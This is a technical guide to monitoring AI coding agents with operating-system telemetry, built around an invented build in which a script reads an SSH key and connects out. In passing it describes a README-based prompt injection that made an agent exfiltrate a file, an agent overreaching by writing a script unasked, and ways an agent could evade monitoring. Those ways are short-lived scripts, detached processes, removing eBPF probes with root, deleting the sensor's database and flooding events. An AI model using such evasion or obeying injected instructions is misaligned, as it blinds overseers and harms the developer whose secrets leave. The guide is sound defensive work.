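# Monitoring AI agents at the operating-system level: process trees, credential reads and outbound connections

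## What the operating system records that agent logs and sandbox rules do not

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can start programs, change files and open network connections on a computer. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way on developers' own machines. The agent's software keeps a framework log of prompts, model replies, tool calls and their results. The operating system handles every process, file and connection that results from those tool calls, and a separate program, called a sensor, can record them as system-level telemetry. Many deployments also have a sandbox policy, a set of rules that allow or refuse the agent's file, process and network operations.

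### The agent loop and the machine beneath it

Most agents share a design that *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides into a model that does the reasoning, a set of tools, and a control loop. The control program, often called a harness, sends the conversation to the model. The model returns text, which may include a tool call, a structured request such as "run this shell command". The model executes nothing itself; the control program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call. *Securing Claude Code* (The Hacker News, 2026), written from the viewpoint of the security vendor Token Security, stresses that the model runs in the provider's cloud, while the program that runs commands and logs in to other services is on the user's machine.

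On that machine, a running program is a process, with its own memory, an identifying number and a parent. Linux creates one in two steps. An existing process copies itself with fork, and the copy then uses exec to replace its program with a different one. The record of which process started which is the process tree, or process lineage. A process can reach the disk or the network only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. When a process opens a file, the kernel returns a file handle, a small number that the process uses to identify the file in later reads and writes. A socket is the equivalent for a network connection.

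*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reduces a program's interactions with the kernel to six operations: fork, exec, exit, read, write and rename. An analyst can use a stream of these events to build a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes and files and whose edges show that one node could have influenced another. On Linux, sensors often collect the events with eBPF, which runs small verified programs inside the kernel.

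### An invented build, seen from both records

In this invented example, a developer asks an agent to build a project, and the agent runs `make`, a standard tool that follows a project's build instructions. One instruction runs a Python script, `stamp.py`. The sandbox policy lets the agent read anything in the developer's home directory, write inside the project directory, and open outbound encrypted web connections so the build can download libraries.

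| Time | Framework log | System-level telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:09.1 | Prompt: build the project | Process 4100 (the agent) sends 38,200 bytes to the model provider |
| 10:02:11.0 | Tool call: shell, command `make` | 4100 forks 4127; 4127 execs `/bin/sh -c make` |
| 10:02:11.1 | No entry | 4127 forks 4128; 4128 execs `/usr/bin/make` |
| 10:02:11.4 | No entry | 4128 forks 4131; 4131 execs the compiler, reads `main.c`, writes `main.o`, exits |
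| 10:02:13.2 | No entry | 4128 forks 4140; 4140 execs `python3 stamp.py` |
| 10:02:13.3 | No entry | 4140 opens `/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519` as handle 3 and reads 411 bytes |
| 10:02:13.4 | No entry | 4140 creates a socket, handle 4, and connects to 203.0.113.40, port 443 |
| 10:02:13.6 | No entry | 4140 writes 1,130 bytes to handle 4 and exits |
| 10:02:13.7 | Tool result: ran make, exit code 0 | 4128 and 4127 exit with code 0 |
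| 10:02:15.2 | Reply: the build succeeded | 4100 receives 2,300 bytes from the model provider |

Every line of the framework log is accurate. An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes, and zero conventionally means success. `make` returns zero when all the build steps have run, whatever else those steps did. Process 4140 opened a private login key, which is a credential read, meaning access to stored secrets such as keys, tokens, passwords or browser cookies. If the key was among the 1,130 bytes that left, the event is also exfiltration, the sending of data to an unauthorised destination. The process tree connects the key to the agent through the chain from 4140 back through 4128 and 4127 to 4100.

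A canary credential is a fake secret that triggers an alert when anything reads or uses it. A developer who had planted one would have learned of the read at once, even though the framework log would have looked the same.

### Why the framework log stops at the first command

A framework log can contain only what the agent's software reports. In the invented build, the control program started one shell and got back one exit code and whatever text the build printed, so a script's actions appear in the tool result only if the script prints them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a tool call before it runs, but cannot see or control what happens once a subprocess takes over. Attackers exploit this by calling a restricted tool through an approved one.

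According to Cui and colleagues, agent logs usually miss generated scripts, native binaries and child processes that carry no logging code. They also describe two ways a compromised agent could deliberately hide more of its activity. It could run a temporary script that finishes and disappears within milliseconds, before polling software checks again. Or it could start a group of processes detached from the terminal session and let the intermediate process exit, which breaks the link an application-level log needs to trace a child process to its parent.

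Even the agent's own steps can be hard to recover. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that current traces rarely mark retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs as distinct phases. In its example, a policy blocks an agent's first attempt to send an email, the agent rewrites the message, and a human approves the second attempt, but the record shows only the email that was sent.

System-level telemetry also differs from an agent log in who writes it. A signature or a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, makes later tampering with a log detectable. But as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, this protects only recorded entries, and no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody wrote down. *Hearsay* (2026) goes further and treats the harness as the adversary, free to omit, invent or alter entries. Checking the harness's record then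 requires an account of the run that the harness did not write. Such an account can be collected where the harness calls the model or where it acts on its environment, since any harness must do both. *Hearsay* keeps its independent ledger on the model side, and system-level telemetry is the counterpart on the environment side.

### What agent vendors log in late 2026

Framework logging has improved a good deal during 2026, and an assessment of a deployment should start from what the products now offer. In August, Anthropic's Compliance API, an interface for auditors and security teams, began giving enterprise customers transcripts of sessions on users' own machines. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta that returns prompts, responses and tool activity in a single session record, with a verified user identity and timestamps. Anthropic's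 *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that the company assembles local transcripts on its servers from requests that reach its API, so they show what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". File and network activity appears only where a tool call or its result mentions it.

The interface returns no data for Claude Code sessions that authenticate with a Claude Console key or run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. It also returns none for customers with a zero-retention arrangement. By default, it cuts each tool input and each text entry in a tool result at 10,000 bytes, though a reviewer can request up to about 1 MiB. It leaves out the model's thinking, the system prompt and all images.

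The other main channel is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting logs, metrics and traces. For Claude Code the export is opt-in, and Anthropic's monitoring reference shows how thin its default is. The event for a finished tool call carries the tool's name, success or failure, duration and the sizes of input and output. The text of the command appears only if an administrator sets a further option. On default settings, then, the log of the invented build would not contain the word "make". Two further details deserve attention from anyone who relies on this stream:

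- A cloned repository's settings file can switch a signal off, unless administrator settings, a command-line settings file or the launch environment fix it.
- When tracing is on, shell commands inherit an identifier that lets a program attach its own activity to the agent's trace. Only programs written to read the identifier will do so, and a script that steals keys is unlikely to be one of them.

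OpenAI offers a similar set for Codex. In an account of its internal practice, OpenAI (2026) lists exportable events for prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the use of external tool servers, plus activity logs through a compliance platform for enterprise and education customers. These records are more detailed than those available a year earlier, but they still don't show what happens inside a subprocess, with one exception for network activity.

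### What a sandbox policy leaves unrecorded

Sandbox rules enforced by the operating system apply to all processes inside the sandbox, including subprocesses, however they started. This is NVIDIA's main reason for preferring such controls to checks inside the application. The rules can be strict. For example, OpenAI's developer documentation describes a default Codex mode that allows writing in the workspace but keeps network access off until the user enables it.

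A sandbox usually records only the actions it refuses. In the invented build, no action broke the rules, so the sandbox recorded nothing. A stricter sandbox that allowed connections only to known hosts would have stopped the contact with 203.0.113.40, and NVIDIA's red team treats control of outbound connections as mandatory. But the team only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, so a sandbox that met every mandatory item could still let `stamp.py` open the key. The team's guidance also anticipates deliberate exceptions, such as permission to read a particular login key that the agent needs for a code host. That exception would allow the read whether its purpose was to fetch source code or to steal the key.

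Refusals may go unrecorded. For a few versions, Claude Code could export an event counting the connections its sandbox proxy had refused, but Anthropic withdrew the event, and versions 2.1.312 and later do not send it. Claude Code still records that a tool call was rejected, but not always which check rejected it.

OpenAI's Codex is the exception mentioned above, because it exports its network proxy's allow decisions as well as its denials. In the invented case, such a proxy would have logged the outbound connection but not the read of the key file, and without that read the connection looks like another download.

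### Three causes behind the same trace

Suppose the sensor did its work and an analyst has the full right-hand column of the table. At least three different stories fit it.

The agent may have followed an indirect prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in content that an agent reads to redirect what it does. NVIDIA lists malicious repositories and pull requests, git histories, agent instruction files and the responses of external tool servers as possible sources. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, a project's README led the agent to a web page with hidden text. The text told the agent to send the machine's account file to a collection server, disguising this as a build step, and the agent did so. In the invented case, similar hidden text would have told the agent to add `stamp.py`.

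It is also possible that there was no attack and the agent wrote `stamp.py` on its own initiative, after wrongly inferring that a release server required proof of the developer's identity. Cui and colleagues allow for such overreach by listing hallucination and unintended framework behaviour alongside prompt injection as sources of harmful system calls.

The remaining explanation is a malicious package. `stamp.py` arrived inside a library that the project depends on, and it would have stolen the key even if the developer had typed `make` by hand. The model could not have refused, because the script's text never entered the conversation.

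The developer has to replace the key in every case, but the rest of the response depends on the cause. If it was a malicious package, the next step is to search every machine that installed the package, including those with no agent. If it was an injection, the next step is to find the poisoned content and any other agents that read it. If the agent overreached, it needs narrower permissions or clearer instructions.

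If the sensor was already running when `stamp.py` reached the disk, telemetry can help to distinguish the package from injection and overreach, because it can show whether a package installer or a process under the agent wrote the file. It cannot distinguish injection from overreach, since in both cases the agent writes the file and then runs it. Any evidence that does would be in the framework log's record of what the agent read beforehand. That evidence may be missing, because a hidden instruction can fall past the 10,000-byte cut in a long tool result or among the web search results that Anthropic's transcripts replace with a placeholder.

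### The semantic gap, and what telemetry cannot show

Researchers call this difficulty the semantic gap between what an agent was told or meant to do and the low-level events a sensor records. Zheng and colleagues write that an agent writing a data analysis script and a compromised agent writing a malicious payload look the same to a system-level monitor. OpenAI reports the same problem in its own operations, where conventional security logs "mostly answer what happened" and defenders have to work out why.

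| Question about the invented build | Framework log | Sandbox record | System-level telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | Yes | No | No |
| Which programs ran? | Only `make` | No | Yes, with parents and arguments |
| Which process opened the key? | No | No, the policy permitted the read | Yes, 4140 |
| Where did the connection go? | No | Only with a proxy that logs allowed traffic | Yes, address and port |
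| Did the key leave the machine? | No | No | Not established |
| Why did it happen? | Perhaps, if the relevant text survived | No | No |

The framework log only partly records why an agent acted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted the action. Having operating-system records as well does not close the gap by itself. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) notes that operating-system events are not automatically linked to agent actions, so someone has to pass stable identifiers down into the tool processes and their logs.

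The table entry reads "not established" because the sensor did not record the content of the data. It counted 411 bytes read and 1,130 bytes sent over an encrypted connection. The sequence is suspicious, but a script that read the key, computed a fingerprint from it and sent the fingerprint could have produced the same numbers. Only captured content would show what was sent, and most sensors do not keep file contents or decrypted traffic by default. The sensor also does not record activity on other machines. If an agent asks a remote service to copy a database, the local telemetry contains only one connection to that service.

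Intent is even harder to establish. Zhao describes an invented case in which a chat interface logs a user's confirmation before an email is sent, and concludes that the record supports only the statement that the interface logged a confirmation under that user's account. Even a complete set of records would not show what the person understood. A model's motives are no easier to determine from its system calls, and a verdict of "hijacked" or "overreaching" will always be an inference from several records.

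Telemetry can be more independent of the agent than the agent's own logs. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) holds that adversaries find kernel-level records fundamentally harder to evade or manipulate than logs written by ordinary programs. Endpoint detection and response (EDR), the security software that many companies already run to record behaviour on a machine and flag or block suspicious patterns, uses the same kinds of process, file and network events. The advantage depends on the agent not controlling the kernel, which Cui and colleagues state as an assumption of their design. It also depends on the sensor keeping up, because under heavy load the system can drop events before the sensor stores them, a problem called event loss. The line for process 4140 proves that something opened the key file, but the absence of such a line would prove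 that nothing did only if the sensor was running, was watching that file and lost no events.

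## Choosing the sensors and where to run them

Whether a sensor was running, was watching the right file and kept every event depends on how it collects events and which machine it runs on. Linux has two main collection methods, the older audit subsystem and eBPF, and Windows and macOS have their own. In all of them, kernel code writes a record of an event to a buffer, and an ordinary program reads the record and stores it. The methods differ in how much they can filter events before they reach the buffer and in what happens when the buffer is full.

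### The Linux audit subsystem

Most Linux distributions include the audit subsystem, so an administrator only has to turn it on and write rules. A rule specifies which system calls or file accesses to record, such as every exec or any read of a particular key file. When a process makes a system call that matches a rule, the kernel puts records in a queue called the backlog. A background program, auditd, receives the records over a socket and appends them to a log file.

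One event usually produces several records. In an example from Elastic's *Auditd Module*, the guide to a log collector that reads the same stream, the kernel sends eight messages when a file is renamed, covering the system call, the paths, the working directory and so on. Messages from different events can arrive mixed together, so the collector has to hold them and join those that belong to the same event. Elastic also warns that a second program registered for the audit stream, such as auditd itself, can interfere with its collector, so anyone adding an audit-based product should check what is already running.

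If records arrive faster than auditd can take them, the backlog overflows. As SUSE documents for its Linux distribution, the default response is a warning in the system log, but an administrator can choose to halt the machine instead. Halting prevents the machine from running without a record, but it happens immediately, without first writing the latest records to disk, so the most recent events can still be lost. On a build server, this setting would also let any runaway build take the machine down. If the disk fills up, auditd stops logging by default.

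### How an eBPF sensor works

An eBPF sensor consists of a small program inside the kernel, called a probe, and a larger program outside it. The probe attaches to a hook, a place in the kernel's code where the kernel will call it. Tracepoints are hooks that kernel developers maintain for this purpose, including one at the start and one at the end of each system call. Kprobes can attach to almost any kernel function, but those functions change between versions. Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks sit where the kernel decides whether to permit an operation, so a probe there can block the operation as well as observe it. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) used only tracepoints because some distributions required a rebuilt kernel before LSM hooks would accept probes.

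The kernel must verify a probe before it can run. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes two steps. The first checks the program's control flow and rejects loops and unreachable instructions, although newer kernels accept loops with a provable limit. The second simulates every possible path from the first instruction, tracking what kind of value each register holds. The kernel does not load a probe that might read memory it should not. This is a large part of why operators accept eBPF on production machines where they would hesitate to load a kernel module, which can crash the system.

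Probes keep information between calls in maps, which are key-value tables in kernel memory. A sensor can use this information to filter events at the source. AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues built, follows fork and exec to track the agent's process tree, and its probes pass on only events from the agent and its descendants.

Records that pass the filter go into a ring buffer, a fixed area of memory that the program outside the kernel reads. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer* page, an attempt to reserve space in a full buffer fails without blocking. The monitored process continues without waiting, but the record is lost. A sensor can count these failures, and buyers should ask whether it does and where the count appears.

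The key read in the invented build shows why the choice of hook matters. When process 4140 opens the key, the tracepoint at the start of the call has the path but not the result, and the tracepoint at the end has the result, handle 3. The later read contains only handle 3 and the number of bytes, so the sensor has to record which file the handle stands for. A sensor that hooks only the start of calls also logs failed attempts. The path it copies is still in the process's own memory, where another thread can change it before the kernel uses it. Agent-Warden, a process and file tracker by Cui and colleagues, avoids false records of failed operations by hooking the return side and acting only when the operation succeeded.

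Some activity avoids system call hooks. A program can map a file into memory and then read its contents without making read calls. It can also use io_uring, an interface that lets a program queue file and network operations for the kernel without making a separate system call for each. Cui and colleagues list both as invisible to Agent-Warden. Memory mapping is the smaller problem, because the program normally has to open the file first and a sensor can record that. But io_uring can also open files, so the practical remedies are to disable it on machines that run agents or to use a sensor with LSM hooks, which the kernel calls whether or not a program uses io_uring.

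### Falco, Tetragon and Tracee

rahalkar.dev's *eBPF for Security Monitoring*, a practitioner's blog post, advises security teams to start from an existing tool rather than write their own. Falco, Tetragon and Tracee are the usual open-source candidates on Linux, and they do rather different jobs.

Falco checks system calls against a set of rules and raises an alert when a call matches one, for instance when an unexpected program opens a password file. It does not output events that match no rule, so an operator who relies on Falco alone has no record of those events to search when a new kind of attack is discovered.

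Tetragon, from the Cilium networking project, records process starts and exits by default. Administrators can write policies that attach it to other kernel functions, filter on their arguments inside the kernel and kill the process. Tracee, from Aqua Security, records events and applies rules to detect suspicious behaviour. It can also save evidence, such as files that a process wrote. All three tools come from server and container security, so operators should expect to adapt the rules for agents, which routinely start shells and run unfamiliar scripts.

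### Windows and macOS

Event Tracing for Windows is the operating system's general-purpose event service. Components called providers emit events from the kernel and from applications. A tracing session collects events from the providers an administrator has enabled, holds them in memory buffers, and passes them to a file or to a program that reads them live. If the buffers fill up, Windows discards events and counts how many were lost.

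Many organisations use Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that installs a driver and a service and writes selected events to the Windows event log. It records each process start with the full command line and the parent process, and it can record network connections, file creation and domain name lookups. However, network connection events are off by default, and Sysmon has no event for an ordinary file read. On a Windows machine, a default Sysmon installation would have recorded `python3 stamp.py` but neither the key read nor the connection. To catch the read, an administrator can enable Windows object-access auditing and put an audit entry on the key file, so that Windows logs a security event when a process opens the file for reading. Sysmon also has a Linux version, but Sekar and colleagues judged its small set of events insufficient for tracing how one file influenced another.

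On macOS, security products use Apple's Endpoint Security framework. A client program subscribes to types of event, such as fork, exec, exit, open, write and rename. For notification events, the system only reports what happened. For authorisation events, it makes the process wait until the client allows or refuses the operation, and it terminates a client that misses the deadline. The client must run as root, the administrator account, and needs an entitlement from Apple and approval on the machine, so most companies buy an EDR product instead of writing a client. The framework reports that a process opened a key file, but not each read that follows. It does not report ordinary internet connections, which products collect through Apple's separate Network Extension framework. Its messages carry sequence numbers, so a client can detect when it has lost events.

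AgentSight does not fill these gaps. Its eBPF capture works only on Linux, and on Windows and macOS it reads the agent's own session files, according to the project page of Zheng and colleagues. Those files are a framework log, so on a Mac AgentSight provides no independent record of what the agent's processes did. Even on Linux, its live view falls back to process snapshots and session files when it lacks root privileges, so an operator needs to confirm which source the view is using.

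### Inside the sandbox, outside it, or on the network

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network, but it shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A network gateway is a separate machine or service that outbound traffic passes through.

| Placement | What it sees | What it misses | Could the agent reach it? |
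|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's container | Files and running processes in that container, mostly by polling | Processes that start and finish between polls | Yes, often as the same user |
| On the host, outside the container | Processes, files and connections in every container that shares the kernel | Activity inside virtual machines and on other machines | Only with root on the host or by escaping the container |
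| Inside the virtual machine | Processes, files and connections in that machine | Other machines, and everything after someone stops the sensor | Yes, if the agent has root there |
| On the machine that hosts the virtual machine | The virtual machine as one process, its disk traffic and its network packets | Programs and file names inside | Only by breaking out of the virtual machine |
| At the network gateway | Destination, time and volume of traffic that passes through | Processes, files, traffic on other routes, and usually encrypted content | Not directly, if the agent has no login for the gateway |

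The agent's own container is a poor place for a sensor. Loading eBPF probes requires kernel privileges, and containers share the host's kernel, so granting those privileges to the agent's container would give the agent power over the host. Running AgentSight in a Docker container, for example, requires privileged host access, according to its project page. That access is reasonable for a separate monitoring container, but not for the agent's. Root can also remove probes after they load, according to rahalkar.dev, so an agent with root over the host kernel can turn off an eBPF sensor.

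The stored record needs the same protection as the sensor. By default, AgentSight's recording command saves its database in the current directory, which will often be a project folder the agent can write to. On Linux, a user who can write to a directory can normally delete the files in it, even those owned by root, so an agent could destroy the evidence without touching the probes. The database may also contain prompts, responses and network targets, which is another reason to move it somewhere the agent cannot read.

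### Virtual machines and hosted agents

Many agent sandboxes use virtual machines because they isolate the agent better than containers do, but this isolation also hides file and process activity from a sensor on the host. When `stamp.py` opens the key inside a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles the request. At most, the host sensor can record the virtual machine's process reading a few blocks from a large disk image. If the guest kernel already has the file in memory, there is no disk read to record. The sensor can detect the connection to 203.0.113.40, because its packets cross a virtual network card that the host provides, but it can't tell which process inside the guest opened it. Specialised tools can inspect a guest's memory from outside and work out which processes are running, but they need detailed knowledge of the guest kernel's data structures, and few organisations use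 them for routine monitoring.

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, causes a similar problem without a full virtual machine, because it handles most system calls in an ordinary program. A host sensor sees the calls which that program makes, not the ones the agent's processes asked for.

Developers' laptops have the same problem, which is easy to overlook. Docker Desktop on a Mac runs containers in a Linux virtual machine. The current Windows Subsystem for Linux, which many developers use for command-line work, also runs in one. An EDR product on the Mac or Windows side does not automatically cover the Linux processes inside these virtual machines.

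A sensor inside the guest solves the visibility problem, but the agent may be able to tamper with it, since sandboxes often give the agent root to install packages. The usual compromise is to run a sensor in the guest, send its records out immediately, and keep an independent network record on the host or gateway. If the guest's records stop while its traffic continues, that alone justifies an alert.

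When an agent runs on the vendor's servers, the customer may have nowhere to put a sensor. The customer controls neither the guest nor the host, and the agent's traffic leaves from the vendor's network. The customer can still use whatever the vendor exports, usually a framework log, and the logs of its own services that the agent uses, such as a code host or a cloud account. Canary credentials also work, since their use triggers an alert wherever the agent runs. If the vendor can run tool calls on the customer's infrastructure, the customer can monitor the kernel there. A buyer who needs system-level telemetry should agree on this with the vendor before signing.

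### What monitoring costs

Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead by timing Claude Code on three tasks on a Linux server, in three runs with the sensor and three without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

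The average is 2.9%, the basis for the advertised "less than 3%", though two of the three tasks were above it. The project page describes the figure as CPU overhead, but the experiment measured elapsed time. That includes time spent waiting for the model to reply, which can vary from run to run, and the paper gives no measure of spread. The extra 1.1 seconds on the writing task may be due only to slower replies. Compilation, probably the task with the most kernel events, slowed down least.

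Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden without a model. Their synthetic workload repeats a cycle of process creation, commands, file reads and writes, and renames 1,000 times. They measured it over 90 rounds with each of two versions of Agent-Warden, which store the tracker's state differently. On an ARM64 machine, both versions added 3.5% to the total time, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On an x86-64 machine, one version added 0.2% and the other 1.1%, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.4 points. Single rounds varied by more than the gap between the versions, so these figures give no reason to prefer either one. Agent-Warden also doesn't record network connections, so the overhead of 0.2% to 3.5% covers only part of the telemetry that an agent deployment needs.

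Both results suggest that a sensor with a narrow scope adds a few per cent of overhead. But neither evaluation counts dropped events, and a sensor that drops events does less work, which lowers its measured overhead. When Sekar and colleagues first compared the overhead of existing collectors, they slowed the workload until each collector lost less than 10% of events, because they considered performance figures meaningless for a system that drops a large share of its input.

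### Event loss under load

Sekar and colleagues measured loss by running programs that made a known number of system calls and checking how many reached the log. They set the collectors to record nearly everything, including all reads and writes, by logging 80 types of system call from every process. Auditd lost nothing in this test, but it made a script that repeatedly starts a small program run about five times slower, and a simulated mail server about eight times slower. Sysdig, a widely used open-source collector, kept up with a compilation of the Linux kernel but lost about 60% of records on the mail-server benchmark when run on many cores, and over 95% in the worst case. Tetragon and Tracee lost about 90% on the mail-server benchmark, and a significant share even during the compilation.

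These figures show that a tool which works well for alerts on selected events can fail badly when used to keep a complete record. They do not predict what a typical installation loses, because the tests ran on Linux 5.19 and 6.2 with the tool versions of that time, and the researchers doubted that Tetragon and Tracee were designed for full system call logging.

The ring buffer fills up mostly because each record takes too long to hand over. On the researchers' 12-core machine, putting a record in the buffer took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the program that reads it took about 2.9. At a combined 3.7 microseconds per system call, a sensor can handle about 270,000 calls a second, while a busy multi-core machine can make millions. A larger buffer helps with a short burst, but it also fills up under sustained load.

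Their own collector, eAudit, gathers records in a small cache for each core before it uses the ring buffer. If each message holds *p* records, and the reader wakes once every *w* messages, the cost per record is

(*t*q + *t*s / *w*) / *p*

where *t*q is the time to queue a message and *t*s the time to wake the reader. With the default values of 100 and 8, this comes to about 0.01 microseconds. In tests with up to 17 million system calls a second, eAudit lost nothing. It added 4% to 5% overhead on the two benchmarks on which sysdig added 57% and 65%.

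Batching increases the number of records waiting in memory, where an attacker with sufficient privileges can erase them. With *N* cores, up to (*N* + *w*) × *p* records may be waiting. The product of this number and the overhead per record does not depend on *p*, and is smallest when *w* is the square root of *N* × *t*s / *t*q, or about 7 on the 12-core machine. With all 12 cores busy, eAudit had about 1,000 unwritten records on average, compared with about 188,000 for sysdig. eAudit also sends the most important events, such as exec and changes of user identity, without waiting for a batch to fill.

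When an AI agent runs a parallel build, unfamiliar package scripts run during a burst of events, so the record of process 4140 opening a key shares buffer space with thousands of compiler reads and may be lost. Sekar and colleagues also expect attackers to create heavy load on purpose so that the records of their actions are lost. The blog post from rahalkar.dev recommends sampling busy events, for example by recording one read in every N. That is sensible for performance work, but it would probably miss a script that reads a key only once. A better filter keeps every exec, every connection and every open of a known secret, and drops routine reads and writes of source files. *Rethinking Provenance Completeness with a Learning-Based Linux Scheduler* (2025) presents Aegis, which treats event loss as a problem of processor time. Its scheduler learns how to divide processor time, with penalties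 for lost events and idle time.

A record can be incomplete even when the buffer never overflows. In *Minding the Gap* (2026), Kimm, Mishra and Sekar examined audit data from a large exercise by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and found about 159,000 files and 11,600 processes that appeared in the log without being identified. One cause was that collection began too late. If a sensor had started just after `stamp.py` opened the key, it would have recorded a read of 411 bytes from handle 3, but not that handle 3 referred to the key. Events can also appear in the wrong order because the clocks of different processor cores disagree slightly, so a child process may seem to act before its parent created it. The researchers' correction looks up the missing details in the running kernel and adds 2.4% to eAudit's overhead. A precaution with less overhead is to start the sensor at boot,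 before any agent.

The programs that analyse the records must keep up too. *TAPAS* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives no event-loss figures, but it reports that its attack detector processed an average of about 81 megabytes of audit data a second on a laptop. The paper cites a rate of roughly 10 megabytes a second for a company with 500 machines. Machines under heavy load can produce far more. In the test by Sekar and colleagues, sysdig wrote 9 gigabytes in three minutes on one machine, or about 50 megabytes a second, so two such machines would produce data faster than the detector could process it. TAPAS is fast partly because it replaces each process's file and network history with a compact numerical summary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot directly report that a given process read a given file, so anyone who wants to find credential reads has to keep the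 underlying events as well.

### A choice for each setting

The choices below apply if the operator wants a searchable history as well as alerts, and if the sensor sends its records to a machine the agent cannot change.

| Setting | Sensor | Placement | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer laptop | On macOS, an EDR product that uses Endpoint Security and Network Extension. On Windows, Sysmon with network events on, plus audit entries on key files. On Linux, an eBPF sensor or audit rules for secrets | The laptop's own operating system, with a second sensor in any Linux virtual machine that runs agents | An agent that can use the developer's administrator rights can stop the sensor |
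| Build server | An eBPF sensor limited to process starts, connections and opens of secrets, with a visible count of dropped events | The host, outside the build containers, from boot | Loss during parallel builds, and builds that run in virtual machines |
| Evaluation cluster | A high-volume collector of the eAudit type, plus a network log | The collector inside each virtual machine, and the network log on the host or gateway | Once an agent has root in its virtual machine, only the network log is independent of it |
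| Hosted agent | Usually none. Vendor exports, the customer's own service logs and canary credentials are the substitutes | The customer's infrastructure, if the vendor can run tool calls there | Without that option, all process and file activity on the vendor's machines |

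## Tying each process to the agent that caused it

A sensor records the agent's processes in the same stream as those of the developer's editor, scheduled backups and dozens of system services. To find the ones an agent caused, most tools mark the agent's first process and all its descendants. This works for the invented build, where a chain of forks connects process 4140 to the agent. It fails when another program starts a process on the agent's behalf, or when the agent only wrote a file that a later process read.

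### The live process tree

The sensor keeps a table of running processes in kernel memory. Each entry holds the process's ID, parent, program and mark. Four kinds of event change the table.

| Event | What the sensor does | In the invented build |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts | Marks the agent's root process | 4100 gets the mark |
| Fork | Adds the child, stores its parent and copies the parent's mark | 4127 gets the mark from 4100, 4128 from 4127, and 4140 from 4128 |
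| Exec | Updates the program name and arguments, and keeps the mark | 4140 becomes `python3 stamp.py` and still has the mark |
| Exit | Moves the entry to a table of ended processes | 4140's entry remains available for late records |

The mark has to survive exec because exec changes most of what identifies a process. A rule that matched the agent's program name would stop matching once the agent started a shell. Since every process has its own mark, the sensor can attribute the key read to the agent with one lookup, without walking up the tree from process 4140 to process 4100.

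Cybereason's *Process Cache*, part of the documentation for a Linux sensor called owLSM, describes how the sensor tracks processes in two tables. The table of running processes uses the process number as its key. The table of ended processes uses a unique identifier and discards the least recently used entries when it is full. The sensor keeps this second table because some records arrive after a process has ended, and because it may need to look up a parent that ended before its child. Only hooks that the kernel waits for may change either table. The fork hook therefore finishes before the child can run anything, and the exit hook finishes before the kernel can reuse the process number.

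A sensor that builds the process tree outside the kernel from buffered records can lose some of them. If it loses one fork record, the child and all its descendants appear unrelated to the agent, so losing a fork record does more damage than losing a read record. Agent-Warden updates its marks inside the kernel and sends only the graph's edges through the ring buffer. If the buffer fills, the stored graph may lose an edge, but the marks should be unaffected.

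The operator also has to specify the root process for the sensor. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine whose rules can identify an agent by the program it executes, such as `claude`. The engine's runner loads the rules and sets the mark before the agent starts. Using a launcher like this is safer than matching names, because many agents run inside a general-purpose interpreter such as Node.js or Python, and matching the interpreter's name would mark every other program that uses it. When an agent runs inside a code editor, the mark should go on the agent's process, because the developer's own terminal would inherit a mark placed on the editor.

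If the sensor starts after the agent, it has to reconstruct the process tree. When owLSM encounters a process it has no entry for, it reads that process's details from the kernel. This recovers the program and the current parent, but the current parent may not be the one that started the process.

### Reused numbers, orphans and threads

Linux assigns process numbers in sequence and starts again from the low ones when it reaches a limit. The traditional limit is 32,768, which a large parallel build can use up quickly, although many current distributions allow about four million. If the sensor misses the exit of an agent's process numbered 4140, the table still marks that number as the agent's, and the next process to receive it, perhaps the developer's mail program, appears to belong to the agent. Even when the live table is correct, a search of the stored record for 4140 a month later can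 return several unrelated processes.

The usual remedy for reused process numbers is to include the start time in the key. Elastic's *ecs process*, which defines the process fields in the company's log format, describes using a globally unique identifier as common practice and gives Sysmon's process GUIDs as an example. Tetragon builds its identifier from the machine's name, a kernel timestamp and the process number. The identifier in the sample event in Tetragon's *Process execution* decodes to `kind-control-plane:11428615636901:51583`. The middle part is the timestamp in nanoseconds, and the timestamp in the parent's identifier is about 39 minutes earlier. Agent-Warden's local-storage version instead attaches the mark to the kernel's own record of the process. The kernel discards the two together, so a new process that reuses the number starts without a mark.

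Containers complicate matching by process ID because each container can have its own numbering. The process in Tetragon's sample has ID 51583 on the host and 50 inside its container. A framework log written in the container would contain 50, so anyone joining that log to the host's telemetry has to translate between the two IDs.

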